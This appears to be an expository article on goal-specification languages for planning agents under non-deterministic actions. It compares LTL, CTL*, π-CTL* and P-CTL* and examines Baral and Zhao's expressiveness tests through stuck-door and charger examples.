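# Comparing the expressiveness of goal-specification languages for agents, and the problem of intuitive goals

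## Goals, policies and actions with uncertain effects

A goal-specification language is a formal language for telling an agent what to achieve. An agent is any system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as a robot or a planning program. The user writes a formula, and the rules of the language determine which ways of acting satisfy it. These languages differ in expressiveness, the range of goals a user can state in them.

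Expressiveness is hard to measure because people usually state a goal in ordinary words before they look for a formula that matches it. Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, call a goal at this stage an "intuitive goal". They ask how one could prove that a language has no formula for some intuitive goal, and when one language is more expressive than another. Both questions are unclear without an exact account of what an agent does when it cannot be sure what its actions will do.

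### Goals beyond a final state

The simplest kind of goal is a condition on the final state. For example, a planner, a program that works out what an agent should do, might look for a sequence of actions that ends with a parcel in the right room. Once the parcel is there, the agent has finished. Many ordinary goals do not have this form. A heating controller has to keep a room warm for as long as it runs, so no final state marks its success. Planning researchers call this a maintenance goal.

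Other goals have a final state but also restrict how the agent gets there. In his doctoral dissertation, *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, Zhao (2010) mentions a robot that must get to a room without hitting the wall, and a car that must stay within four miles of a petrol station throughout its journey. The petrol-station goal is odd because it concerns detours to a station that the car could make but probably will not.

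A user could in principle give the agent a list of every acceptable course of events, but the list would usually be endless and would go out of date as soon as the surroundings changed. Zhao says this is why users need a goal language, which gives them a short way to specify the behaviour they want. Ordinary language is short too, but it is often ambiguous. Baral and Zhao point out in their first paper on the subject, *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* (2004), that even "achieve p" can mean several different goals once actions can go wrong. The user may want the agent to make sure of p, to try its best for p, or to prefer a guaranteed p to a merely possible one. A formula specifies which of these the user means, so a program can check a proposed way of acting against it.

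In 1959 John McCarthy proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that people would improve just by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it. Zhao similarly divides an agent's design into a description of the world, a control mechanism that picks actions, and users' directives. In his judgment, researchers had worked a great deal on the first two and much less on directives.

### Domains, policies and paths

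A domain consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function Φ. For each state s and action a, Φ(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when the agent does a in s. The action is deterministic in s if that set has one member and non-deterministic if it has several. Φ does not assign probabilities to the possible next states. Propositions such as p ("the door is open") are true in some states and false in others. Baral and Zhao assume that an action called nop is available in every state and leaves that state unchanged.

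When all actions are deterministic, a plan can be a fixed list of actions. With non-deterministic actions, a fixed list is often useless because the right third step depends on how the second one turned out. The agent needs a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state, so π(s) is the action for state s. It is history-dependent if the choice depends on all the states so far. Baral and Zhao work mostly with memoryless policies and assume that the agent can see which state it is in.

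A path of the domain is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which, for every i, some action aᵢ has sᵢ₊₁ among its possible results in sᵢ. A path of the policy π is a path of the domain that can occur when the agent follows π, so that sᵢ₊₁ ∈ Φ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) for every i. Paths are infinite even for tasks that end, because an agent with nothing left to do can keep doing nop. This lets one definition cover both reaching a condition and maintaining one. Most domains contain many paths that a given policy will never produce.

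A goal language, then, is a set of formulas together with a rule for when a policy satisfies one. The notation is

(s, Φ, π) ⊨ g

which means that policy π satisfies goal g from the initial state s in the domain Φ. For a given formula, state and domain, the satisfying set is the set of all policies that pass:

{π : (s, Φ, π) ⊨ g}

Baral and Zhao write the set of policies that satisfy a goal in a given situation as Pset. This set captures everything that the goal contributes to the agent's choice in that situation. If two formulas have the same set there, an agent has exactly the same options under either.

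### Temporal operators for one path and for many

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the simplest of the logics that planning researchers use for goals. Its formulas are true or false at a position on a single path. Besides "and", "or" and "not" it has four operators, and at position j on the path they work as follows:

- ◯f ("next f") is true when f is true at position j + 1.
- □f ("always f") is true when f is true at j and at every later position.
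- ◇f ("eventually f") is true when f is true at j or at some later position.
- f U g ("f until g") is true when g is true at j or at some later position, and f is true at every position from j up to that point.

The goal of keeping a room warm is written □warm, and the goal of reaching a room without hitting the wall is written (¬hit) U room. The operators can be nested, and their order matters. The formula ◇□p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever, while □◇p means only that p holds infinitely often.

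With deterministic actions and a known initial state, a plan produces one path, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that path. A policy in a non-deterministic domain has many paths, and the formula may be true of some and false of others. Zhao counts a policy as satisfying an LTL goal only if all its paths do, so a policy satisfies ◇p only if it guarantees that p eventually holds. If no policy can guarantee this, no policy satisfies the goal, and the formula gives the agent no reason to prefer a good attempt to no attempt.

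The branching-time logic CTL* can express weaker goals because it adds two quantifiers over paths. Ef is true at a state when some path of the domain that starts there satisfies f, and Af is true when every such path does. CTL* therefore has both path formulas, which are true or false of a path, and state formulas, which are true or false at a state. Applying E or A to a path formula produces a state formula.

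CTL* can express conditions on detours. Suppose a robot has to travel to B and must never be more than two steps from a charging station. Let c stand for "a charging station is here" and b for "the robot is at B". Zhao writes the goal as

(c ∨ E◯c ∨ E◯E◯c) U b

At each state before B, the robot has a charger at most two steps away along some path. That path need not be part of the robot's own route, so no LTL formula can express this condition.

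### Whose paths?

E should cover every path in the domain for the charging-station goal, but this causes trouble for the simpler task of reaching p. Baral and Zhao showed this in 2004 with a domain of five states in which p is true only in s₄. From the initial state s₁, the agent can head towards s₄ through s₂ or s₃, but chance decides which. It can also go straight to s₅, a dead end from which it cannot reach s₄.

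An agent that heads for s₅ is not trying to reach p, yet it satisfies E◇p. Some path of the domain leads from s₁ to s₄, so E◇p is true at s₁ regardless of the agent's policy. A◇p, by contrast, is too strict. In s₂ the agent has an action that is certain to lead to s₄, so some policy guarantees p from there. But A◇p is false at s₂, because the domain also contains paths on which the agent does something else. Since nop is available everywhere, the agent could always stay still for ever, so A◇p is true only in states where p already holds.

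All state formulas of CTL* share the fault of these two. Whether a state formula is true depends on the state and on Φ, but not on the policy π, so either every policy in the domain satisfies it or none does. An agent therefore cannot use such a goal to choose between policies.

Zhao extends his convention from LTL to CTL* by using path formulas as goals and requiring them on all paths of the policy. This does not fully account for the policy, because an E inside the formula still ranges over all paths in the domain, including those the policy never follows. For example, □E◇p seems to express "never let p slip out of reach", but in the five-state domain an agent that waits in s₁ forever satisfies it, since some path in the domain always leads to p even though the agent never takes it.

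Baral and Zhao's remedy is to add two quantifiers that range only over the policy's paths. Eπf is true at a state when some path of the policy from that state satisfies f, and Aπf is true when every such path does. CTL* extended with these quantifiers is called π-CTL*. Its goals are state formulas, because a policy has many paths and no single path is the right one to judge it by. The same quantifiers can express maintenance. A policy maintains p exactly when none of its paths reaches a state where p is false, which can be written as Aπ□p or, equivalently, ¬Eπ◇¬p.

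They could have reinterpreted E and A so that the old symbols covered only the policy's paths. They kept both pairs because some goals need both. Consider E◇p → Eπ◇p. If the domain offers any path to p, then the policy must offer one too; if p is out of reach from the start, the agent satisfies the formula even by doing nothing. That sounds lax, but it is useful when the user has a second wish in reserve. One of Baral and Zhao's formulas for such a case is

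Aπ□((E◇p → Eπ◇p) ∧ (¬E◇p → Aπ◇q))

In every state the agent may reach, it must keep p reachable as long as the domain contains a path to p. Once no such path exists, it must guarantee q. Here E describes the paths available to the agent in the domain, and Eπ describes the paths it may follow under its policy.

### A door that may stay shut

A stuck door shows the operators at work. The domain has two states, shut and open, and p is true when the door is open. The agent can push or wait. A push at the shut door may open it or may leave it shut, and an open door stays open whatever the agent does:

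- Φ(shut, push) = {shut, open}
- Φ(shut, wait) = {shut}
- Φ(open, push) = Φ(open, wait) = {open}

The door is only an illustration. The underlying domain comes from Baral and Zhao's 2006 paper, where it appears as a bare diagram labelled Φ₂. Waiting corresponds to their nop action.

Suppose the door is shut and the agent's policy is to push it. For every n ≥ 1, the policy has a path on which the door first opens on the nth push. It has one more path, on which the door never opens. Φ allows this path because any push at a shut door can leave it shut.

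Planning researchers distinguish three grades of policy, and Baral and Zhao give a formula for each. Under a weak policy, the agent may reach p (Eπ◇p). Under a strong cyclic policy, p is always reachable (Aπ□Eπ◇p). Under a strong policy, the agent is certain to reach p (Aπ◇p). The table compares pushing with waiting, starting from the shut state.

| Formula | True when | Push | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
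| E◇p | some path of the domain leads to an open door | true | true |
| A◇p | every path of the domain leads to an open door | false | false |
| Eπ◇p (weak) | some path of the policy leads to an open door | true | false |
| Aπ□Eπ◇p (strong cyclic) | from every state the policy may lead to, one of its paths leads to an open door | true | false |
| Aπ◇p (strong) | every path of the policy leads to an open door | false | false |

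Pushing is weak because the first push may work. It is strong cyclic because the next push may succeed however many have failed. It is not strong, because there is a path on which the door never opens. The domain has four memoryless policies, one for each way of choosing an action in each state. E◇p accepts all four and A◇p accepts none, so these two CTL* formulas do not distinguish pushing from waiting. Aπ◇p also accepts none, and the remaining two formulas accept the two policies that push when the door is shut.

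Researchers who work with strong cyclic policies commonly make a further assumption about the world, that an endless run of bad luck is impossible. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the usual fairness condition: if the agent applies an action infinitely often, each of its possible effects occurs infinitely often. This condition rules out the path on which the door stays shut for ever, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually opens it. A fixed chance of success would have nearly the same effect. If each push worked with probability one half, the probability that the door was still shut after n pushes would be 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

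The fairness condition is not always reasonable, though. *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo, 2021) associates strong cyclic policies with environments that behave randomly, and strong policies with environments that may work against the agent. Someone leaning on the other side of the door would move the example from the first case to the second. π-CTL* has no built-in fairness condition. Aπ covers every path that Φ allows, so pushing does not satisfy Aπ◇p.

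State s₂ of the 2004 domain distinguishes a weak policy from a strong cyclic one, which the door example can't do because the agent can always push again after a failed push. One action in s₂ always leads to s₄, where p is true, so a policy that uses it is strong. A second action leads either to s₄ or back to s₂, like a push at the door, and a policy that relies on it is strong cyclic but not strong. A third leads either to s₄ or to the dead end s₅, and a policy that relies on it is only weak, because the agent can't reach p from s₅. When the first action is unavailable, Baral and Zhao rank the second above the third.

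Strong and strong cyclic policies are always weak, but a strong policy can fail the strong cyclic formula, so the three formulas do not quite form a hierarchy. For example, an agent that is certain to reach p but then moves to a state from which it can never get back satisfies Aπ◇p and violates Aπ□Eπ◇p, because □ still applies after the agent reaches p. A strong policy does satisfy the strong cyclic formula if the agent stops when it reaches p, as planners usually assume, or if p is permanent once achieved, as it is with the door.

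Planners still use these distinctions. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) presents PACTL-XR, a planner that takes a goal in two parts, a condition on the final state and a condition that must hold all the way there. The user also chooses whether the policy should be weak, strong or strong cyclic. In tests on strong cyclic policies in four benchmark domains, a version of the planner solved every task and scored close to the best rival, which accepts only final-state goals. The second condition cannot contain temporal operators, so the planner handles only a small part of what π-CTL* can express.

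### How the question arose

Researchers first developed temporal logics to specify computer programs, and, as Baral and Zhao remark, nobody asks a program to try its best to sort. Planning researchers borrowed these logics as goal languages, and Bacchus and Kabanza's *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (1998) did much to establish the practice for actions with certain effects. Pistore and Traverso turned to uncertain effects in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2001), noting that a user may want some requirements to hold on all executions of a plan and others on only some. In *Planning with a Language for Extended Goals* (2002), Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso doubted that the existing logics were adequate, arguing that users still could not specify goals like trying to achieve something whenever possible, or turning to something else after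 a failure. They designed a special-purpose language with operators for trying and failing. Baral and Zhao replied in 2004. They credited Dal Lago and colleagues with being the first to raise the problem, but traced it to the paths that E and A range over, and argued that users who stay within temporal logic can keep combining the new goals with the temporal goals they already know how to write. In 2006 Baral and Zhao conceded more, arguing that some intuitive goals cannot be expressed in π-CTL* either, and they added quantifiers over policies, "there is a policy" and "for all policies", to express them. Proving that a goal cannot be expressed in π-CTL* requires ruling out infinitely many formulas, so it cannot be done by rejecting candidates one by one.

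## A test that relies on which policies intuitively satisfy a goal

Baral and Zhao use an indirect argument that covers all the formulas at once. They look for a policy that meets the goal in one domain and fails it in another, even though every formula of the language has the same truth value in both cases. A formula that expressed the goal would be true in one case and false in the other, so the language has no such formula.

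### Two doors

Baral and Zhao's example amounts to adding one action to the stuck door. In the original domain, Φ₂, the agent can only push or wait. In a second domain, Φ₁, pushing and waiting have the same results, but the agent also has a key that is certain to open the door, so Φ₁(shut, key) = {open}. Using the key on an open door leaves it open. They call the key action a₁ and the push a₂.

Suppose the user wants a guarantee that the door will open, but will accept less if no guarantee is possible. Baral and Zhao state this in words as a goal G that applies in every state the agent passes through. If some policy is certain to achieve p (the door being open) from that state, the agent must guarantee p. Otherwise, it must keep p reachable.

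The policy "always push" meets G in Φ₂, because nothing the agent can do there guarantees an open door, and pushing keeps an open door reachable. It fails G in Φ₁, because the agent has a key there and doesn't use it.

π-CTL* has a suitable formula for each domain alone. The user can write Aπ◇p in Φ₁, which only policies that use the key satisfy, and Aπ□Eπ◇p in Φ₂, which only policies that push satisfy. The difficulty is finding one formula for both domains, which the user needs if nobody knows in advance whether the agent will have a key. The table lists what the agent may do at the shut door under three formulas and under G.

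| Goal | With the key (Φ₁) | Without the key (Φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Aπ◇p | key | nothing |
| Aπ□Eπ◇p | key or push | push |
| Eπ◇p | key or push | push |
| G, in words | key | push |

Each of the three formulas either allows pushing in both domains or forbids it in both. G allows it only in Φ₂.

### Why π-CTL* has no formula for G

The same is true of every other formula of π-CTL*, and the proof has three steps.

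Both domains have the same paths. A path is a sequence of states and does not record the agent's actions. In both domains, a shut door may stay shut or open at the next step, and an open door stays open. A push can already open the door, so the key adds no new path.

The second step is that "always push" has the same paths in both domains, since a push has the same possible results in both.

The third step is an induction on the structure of formulas. The claim is that, when the agent always pushes, every state formula has the same truth value in Φ₁ as in Φ₂, whether the door is shut or open, and every path formula has the same truth value at each position of each path. The cases are as follows:

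- A proposition such as p depends only on the state, and the states are the same in both domains.
- If two formulas each have the same truth value in both domains, so do their negations and their combinations with "and" and "or".
- Ef and Af are true at a state if f is true of some path, or of every path, that starts there. Both domains have the same paths, and f has the same truth value on each of them.
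- Eπf and Aπf work in the same way, with the paths of the policy in place of the paths of the domain.
- The truth of ◯f, □f, ◇f or f U g at a position depends only on f and g at positions of the same path.
- A state formula inside a path formula takes its truth value from the state at the current position.

Every formula is built from propositions in finitely many of these steps, so the claim holds for every formula. If some formula expressed G, it would be true of "always push" in Φ₂ and false of it in Φ₁, which contradicts the claim. Baral and Zhao credit this proof to the logician Vladimir Lifschitz.

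Both the 2006 paper and Zhao's dissertation state the claim only for the shut state, which leaves a small gap in the induction. The claim must also cover the open state, because a path that starts at a shut door may reach an open one, and a formula such as ◯f then depends on what is true there. Adding the open state to the claim, as above, closes the gap.

The proof also shows why π-CTL* cannot express G. The truth of a π-CTL* formula depends only on the paths of the domain and the paths of the policy the agent is following, and both are the same in Φ₁ and Φ₂ when the agent always pushes. G also depends on what else the agent could have done, which differs between Φ₁ and Φ₂.

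Zhao uses a similar pair of domains against CTL*. In one domain, the agent has two actions, one that always leads to state s₂ and one that always leads to s₃. In the other, it has a single action that may lead to either state. The agent can choose which state it reaches only in the first domain, but both domains have the same paths, so every CTL* formula has the same truth value in both. The two-door argument also holds for history-dependent policies, where Zhao again uses an agent that pushes regardless of what has happened so far.

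### The general test

Baral and Zhao turn the example into a general criterion, Definition 8 of their 2006 paper. Write P(Φ) for the set of policies that a language L allows in the domain Φ, and Pset(f, Φ, s) for the satisfying set of the formula f in Φ from the initial state s. An intuitive goal g is not expressible in L if there are domains Φ and Φ′, with initial states s and s′, that meet two conditions:

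1. For every formula f of L, Pset(f, Φ, s) ∩ P(Φ′) = Pset(f, Φ′, s′) ∩ P(Φ).
2. Some policy in both P(Φ) and P(Φ′) intuitively satisfies g in Φ from s, but does not intuitively satisfy it in Φ′ from s′.

In the door example, Φ is the domain without the key and Φ′ is the domain with it. The intersections in the first condition restrict the comparison to policies that exist in both domains. Without the intersections, the condition would fail for an irrelevant reason: Aπ□Eπ◇p accepts policies that use the key in Φ′ but cannot accept them in Φ, where there is no key.

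The first condition covers all the shared policies, which here are the four that push or wait in each state. The lemma deals only with "always push", but the same proof works for the other three because pushing and waiting have the same results in both domains. The condition is stronger than the argument requires, since each formula only needs to give the same result in both domains for the one policy mentioned in the second condition.

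Only the second condition relies on intuition. The first is a mathematical claim about formulas and their semantics, which a proof can settle. Baral and Zhao admit that the second is informal and that making it precise would require specifying which policies "intuitively" satisfy a goal. They then offer a different comparison, between two formal languages, that avoids the problem. Zhao later restates the test for goals that are already mathematical objects.

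Still, the test needs very little intuition. For the two doors, people only have to judge that pushing is acceptable without the key and unacceptable with it. They don't have to decide what G requires in more complicated domains. The result therefore applies to every goal for which people would make these two judgments, including several readings of "try your best to open the door" that differ elsewhere. A user who thinks pushing is fine even with the key has a different goal, which Aπ□Eπ◇p may well express, so this disagreement doesn't reveal a flaw in the proof.

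A better objection is that the judgment about Φ₁ assumes that a door can resist pushing forever. Under the fairness condition that researchers often attach to strong cyclic policies, an agent that keeps pushing is certain to open the door eventually, so it meets G even if it never uses the key. But a small change to the example restores the result. Suppose a push either opens the door or permanently jams the lock, and the user wants a policy that is guaranteed from the start to succeed if one exists, and otherwise one that might succeed. Pushing is now acceptable only if there is no key, whether or not the world is fair. The key still adds no new path, so the same proof applies.

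### Quantifying over policies

To state G in a formula, Baral and Zhao need a way to write "some policy is certain to achieve p". They add two quantifiers to π-CTL* and call the result P-CTL*:

- EPf is true at a state if there is a policy π′ in the domain such that f is true there when the agent follows π′.
- APf is true at a state if f is true there under every policy in the domain.

Inside EPf, the operators Eπ and Aπ refer to the new policy π′ instead of the policy the agent is following. So EPAπ◇p means that some policy guarantees p from the current state. Like the state formulas of CTL*, this formula isn't useful as a goal by itself, because its truth doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Baral and Zhao therefore use such formulas as conditions inside goals that begin with Eπ or Aπ.

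Their formula for G is

Aπ□((EPAπ◇p → Aπ◇p) ∧ (¬EPAπ◇p → Aπ□Eπ◇p))

In every state the agent may reach, its policy must guarantee p if any policy can, and otherwise must keep p reachable.

The policy "always push" satisfies the formula in Φ₂. At the shut door, the agent can only push or wait, and neither guarantees p, so EPAπ◇p is false and the first implication is automatically true. The second implication requires Aπ□Eπ◇p, which is true because at every point the next push may succeed. At the open door, p already holds, so EPAπ◇p and Aπ◇p are both true, and so are both implications.

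In Φ₁ the policy that uses the key guarantees p, so EPAπ◇p is true at the shut door. The first implication now requires the agent's own policy to satisfy Aπ◇p. "Always push" doesn't, because it has a path on which the door never opens. An agent that uses the key satisfies Aπ◇p and therefore the whole formula. An agent that waits at the shut door fails the formula in both domains.

The induction that ruled out π-CTL* does not work for P-CTL* because the step for EP fails. Whether EPf is true depends on all the policies in the domain, and Φ₁ has policies that Φ₂ lacks.

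Baral and Zhao also apply the new quantifiers to a robot that must always be able to reach a charger. The robot is on its way to a destination B. At every point of the journey it must be able, if necessary, to switch to a new policy that is certain to reach a charging station. With c for "a charging station is here" and b for "the robot is at B", their formula is

Aπ□((EPAπ◇c) U b)

The new formula requires a policy that works regardless of luck. The earlier requirement was only that a charger be at most two steps away along some path, and the robot could still miss that charger through bad luck.

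Baral and Zhao say that CTL* and π-CTL* do not quite capture this goal. They give no separate proof, but their test can be used to prove it. Suppose the robot can either drive straight to B, where there is no way back to a charger, or try a stiff gate with a charger behind it. In one domain it has a key to the gate, and in the other it can only push. With the key, the policy of driving straight to B meets the goal, because before setting off the robot had a certain way to reach the charger. Without the key, the same policy fails. Yet both domains have the same paths, and the policy has the same single path in both, so no formula of π-CTL* is true in one case and false in the other. Having an unused key makes a policy acceptable here, whereas it makes one unacceptable in the stuck door example.

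Baral and Zhao found that an earlier logic for games, ATL, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, also quantifies over policies. In ATL the next state is fixed once every player has moved, so an action with uncertain effects has to be represented as two moves, one by the agent and one by a second player who picks the result. Zhao works through such a translation and argues that ATL, unlike P-CTL*, cannot distinguish all the paths in a domain from the paths that result from following some policy. He leaves open whether ATL could still represent the goals of P-CTL*.

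### What the test cannot detect

The test can show that no formula in a language expresses a goal, but not that a particular formula does. The P-CTL* formula gives the right answers for the two doors, but to express G, it would have to agree with G for every policy from every initial state of every domain. Checking more domains adds examples without proving this.

This limitation matters in practice because a plausible formula can easily differ from the description it is meant to express. The charger formula begins with Aπ□, so it requires (EPAπ◇c) U b at every step, including those after the robot arrives. A robot that reaches B and then leaves permanently violates the formula, even though the goal as described doesn't require the robot to stay at B or keep returning.

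Another of Baral and Zhao's examples has a similar problem. The agent should maintain p, but if it can't be sure of doing so, it should maintain q until p becomes true. Their formula is

Aπ□((APEπ¬□p → Aπ(q U p)) ∧ (EPAπ□p → Aπ□p))

Here APEπ¬□p means that, under every policy, p may fail at some point. The formula q U p is true only if p eventually becomes true. If p has become impossible, an agent that maintains q forever still violates the formula, although it seems to be doing what the user asked. The two-domain test does not detect this problem.

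The test also misses some goals that a language cannot express. One example involves the fragment of π-CTL* that has no E or A, applies Eπ and Aπ only to LTL formulas, and combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". This fragment cannot express the goal that p holds at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) of every path of the policy, with no restriction on the odd steps. For instance, a security robot might have to report its position at every second step, and may or may not report in between.

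Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that LTL cannot express this condition even for a single path. One might try the formula

p ∧ □(p → ◯¬p) ∧ □(¬p → ◯p)

but this forces p to alternate between true and false, so it wrongly rejects a path on which p is always true. To rule out all formulas, Wolper considers paths on which p is true for the first i steps, false for one step and true ever after. He proves that a formula with n occurrences of ◯ has the same truth value on all such paths with i > n. The proof is another induction. Each ◯ moves one step closer to the point where p fails, and n of them are too few to reach it. The operators □, ◇ and U can look further ahead, but they cannot count whether the distance is odd or even.

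Steps are numbered from 0, so p fails at step i, and the path meets the even-step condition exactly when i is odd. Any LTL formula with n occurrences of ◯ has the same truth value on the paths with i = n + 1 and i = n + 2, but only one of these paths meets the condition.

The fragment with Eπ and Aπ also has no formula for the even-step goal. For each i, there is a corridor of i + 2 rooms in which p is false only in the second-last room. An agent that walks to the end and stays there has exactly one path, which is Wolper's path for that i. When a policy has only one path, Eπf and Aπf are both true exactly when f is true of that path. For such a policy, a formula of the fragment is therefore equivalent to the LTL formula left after deleting its quantifiers, and Wolper's theorem applies to that LTL formula.

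Baral and Zhao's test can never reveal this. Suppose that some policy meets the even-step goal in Φ from s but not in Φ′ from s′. Then in Φ′ the policy has a path on which p is false at some even step, say step 2k. Now take the formula

Eπ◯…◯¬p, with 2k occurrences of ◯.

The formula is true of the policy in Φ′ and false of it in Φ, and it belongs to the fragment. So whenever two domains satisfy the second condition of Definition 8 for this goal, they violate the first. This holds even if the first condition is relaxed to cover only that policy, because the formula distinguishes Φ from Φ′ for that policy.

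The test requires a single pair of domains on which every formula fails, whereas Wolper's argument finds a pair for each formula, with longer corridors for formulas that contain more occurrences of ◯. *On Expressive Power and Class Invariance* (Wang and Dechesne, 2009) describes the general distinction between distinguishing power and expressive power. A language's distinguishing power is its ability to separate two models with a formula that is true in one and false in the other. Its expressive power is its ability to define a whole class of models with one formula. Two languages with the same expressive power always have the same distinguishing power, but the converse can fail. For instance, if each state has only finitely many successors, basic modal logic separates the same pairs of models as its extension with infinitely long conjunctions, but the extension can define more classes.

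Wang and Dechesne also show that the difference disappears when there are only finitely many models to separate and the language has "and", "or" and "not". Their construction also works for goals. Call an initial state, a domain and a policy together a case, and suppose that a goal accepts some cases from a finite list and rejects the others. If the language has a formula to separate each accepted case from each rejected one, the user can take each accepted case, use "and" to join the formulas that separate it from all the rejected cases, and then use "or" to join the results. The construction fails for the even-step goal because it would need separating formulas for violations at step 0, step 2, step 4 and so on, and no finite formula can include them all.

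A modified test could allow the pair of cases to depend on the formula. A goal would count as inexpressible if, for every formula, there were two cases where the formula has the same truth value but only one satisfies the goal. In any language with negation, this test finds every inexpressible goal, because if a formula distinguishes every pair of cases that the goal distinguishes, either the formula or its negation matches the goal everywhere. However, two intuitive judgments may no longer be enough. This hardly matters for the even-step goal, because its wording settles every case. For a goal like "try your best", a proof of this kind could require judgments about an endless series of domains.

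Definition 8 is therefore sound as a sufficient condition but not as a definition. Mathematicians often write "if" in a definition when they mean "if and only if", and on that reading the even-step goal would count as expressible in a fragment that has no formula for it. Zhao mistakenly relies on this reading in an appendix to his dissertation. To prove that one language can express everything another can, he assumes that the larger language cannot express some goal and infers that two domains of the kind the test requires must exist. The even-step goal shows that this inference is invalid. His conclusion is still true when the larger language keeps the smaller one's formulas, policies and satisfying sets, and it can be proved without the test, because a formula that expresses the goal in the smaller language also expresses it in the larger one.

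## Comparing two formal languages without appeal to intuition

Baral and Zhao's second method compares one goal language with another. Each language has an exact rule for which policies satisfy which formulas, so nobody has to judge what a policy intuitively achieves. Definition 9 of their 2006 paper lists the conditions under which one language is "more expressive (in a conservative sense)" than another.

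### The four conditions

Let L₁ be the candidate for the more expressive language and L₂ the other. Write F₁ and F₂ for their sets of formulas, and P₁(Φ) and P₂(Φ) for the policies they allow in a domain Φ. Pset₁(f, Φ, s) is the satisfying set of f in L₁. Gset₁(π, Φ, s) is the set of formulas of L₁ that the policy π satisfies in Φ from s. Pset₂ and Gset₂ are the corresponding sets for L₂. Then L₁ is more expressive than L₂ if all of the following hold:

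1. F₂ ⊆ F₁. Every formula of L₂ is also a formula of L₁.
2. P₂(Φ) ⊆ P₁(Φ) for every domain Φ. Every policy of L₂ is also a policy of L₁.
3. Pset₂(f, Φ, s) = Pset₁(f, Φ, s) ∩ P₂(Φ) for every f in F₂, every Φ and every s. An old formula accepts the same old policies in both languages.
4. Gset₂(π, Φ, s) = Gset₁(π, Φ, s) ∩ F₂ for every Φ, every π in P₂(Φ) and every s. An old policy satisfies the same old formulas in both languages.

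The word "conservative" comes from logic, where a conservative extension of a theory adds vocabulary but no new theorems in the old vocabulary. Here L₁ can add formulas, policies or both, but it cannot change whether an old policy satisfies an old formula.

This excludes some changes that look like improvements. Suppose someone had reinterpreted the E of CTL* to cover only the policy's paths, which Baral and Zhao chose not to do. At the shut door, E◇p would then accept only the two memoryless policies that push, instead of all four. The revised language could express goals that CTL* cannot, but under Definition 9 neither language is more expressive than the other, because the existing formula E◇p has a different meaning in each.

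Conditions 3 and 4 are the same requirement written in two ways. Fix a domain and an initial state, and imagine a table for each language with a row for every formula in F₂, a column for every policy in P₂(Φ), and a tick wherever the policy satisfies the formula. Condition 3 compares the two tables row by row and condition 4 compares them column by column. Either way, the tables match exactly when

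(s, Φ, π) ⊨ f in L₂ if and only if (s, Φ, π) ⊨ f in L₁

for every old formula f and old policy π. Zhao proves the equivalence as Proposition 28 of his dissertation. For one direction, assume condition 3 and take an old policy π and an old formula f. If π satisfies f in L₂, then π is in Pset₂(f, Φ, s), so by condition 3 it is in Pset₁(f, Φ, s), and f is therefore in Gset₁(π, Φ, s). If π satisfies f in L₁, then π is in both Pset₁(f, Φ, s) and P₂(Φ), so condition 3 puts it in Pset₂(f, Φ, s). The argument from condition 4 to condition 3 is the same with formulas and policies exchanged, so the definition could do without one of them.

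### Applying the definition to π-CTL* and P-CTL*

P-CTL* keeps all of π-CTL*'s rules for building formulas and adds rules for EP and AP, so it contains every π-CTL* formula. Both languages allow exactly the memoryless policies. Zhao proves the remaining requirement, that the two languages agree about π-CTL*'s formulas and policies, by induction on the structure of formulas.

A proposition is true in the same states in both languages. For larger formulas, each shared operator has the same definition in both. For example, Eπf is true in either language when some path of the policy satisfies f, and by the induction hypothesis the same paths satisfy f in both. The definitions of EP and AP do not matter because π-CTL* formulas never contain these operators. P-CTL* is therefore more expressive than π-CTL* in the conservative sense. The same reasoning works if both languages use history-dependent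 policies, but it does not work for comparing P-CTL* with its own history-dependent version.

### Goals that carry over to the larger language

Proposition 2 of the 2006 paper connects Definition 9 to intuitive goals. If L₁ is more expressive than L₂ and the two languages allow the same policies in every domain, then L₁ can express every intuitive goal that L₂ can. Baral and Zhao do not prove this, but a short proof is available.

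Say that a formula f of a language expresses a goal g if, in every domain and from every initial state, the policies of that language that satisfy f are exactly those that meet g. Suppose f expresses g in L₂. By condition 1, f is also a formula of L₁. Since P₁(Φ) = P₂(Φ),

Pset₁(f, Φ, s) = Pset₁(f, Φ, s) ∩ P₂(Φ) = Pset₂(f, Φ, s)

The first step holds because every policy in Pset₁(f, Φ, s) belongs to P₁(Φ), which is the same set as P₂(Φ). The second step is condition 3. So f accepts the same policies in both languages and expresses g in L₁ too. This argument requires only that f picks out the policies that meet g, so we don't need to know which policies those are.

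The assumption that L₁ and L₂ allow the same policies matters because Definition 9 does not restrict how old formulas treat new policies. If L₁ allowed more policies than L₂, f might accept a new policy that does not meet g.

Zhao makes a similar argument about π-CTL* and P-CTL* in the body of his dissertation. Neither that argument nor the direct proof above requires the two-domain test, which the flawed proof in his appendix relies on.

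### Synonyms and new names

Every language satisfies Definition 9 with respect to itself, so "more expressive" means "at least as expressive". We can't fix this by calling L₁ strictly more expressive when it satisfies the definition with respect to L₂ but L₂ doesn't satisfy it with respect to L₁, because a language could then count as strictly more expressive just for having two ways to write the same thing.

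For example, □f is true exactly when ¬◇¬f is true, so users could state all the same goals in π-CTL* without □, using slightly longer formulas. But full π-CTL* satisfies Definition 9 with respect to this reduced language and has formulas that the reduced language lacks, so the repaired definition would count it as strictly more expressive. Zhao argues in the same way that P-CTL* is strictly more expressive than π-CTL*. He shows that P-CTL* satisfies the definition and then points out that the two sets of formulas differ. He is right about P-CTL*, but the same argument would prove that □ adds expressive power.

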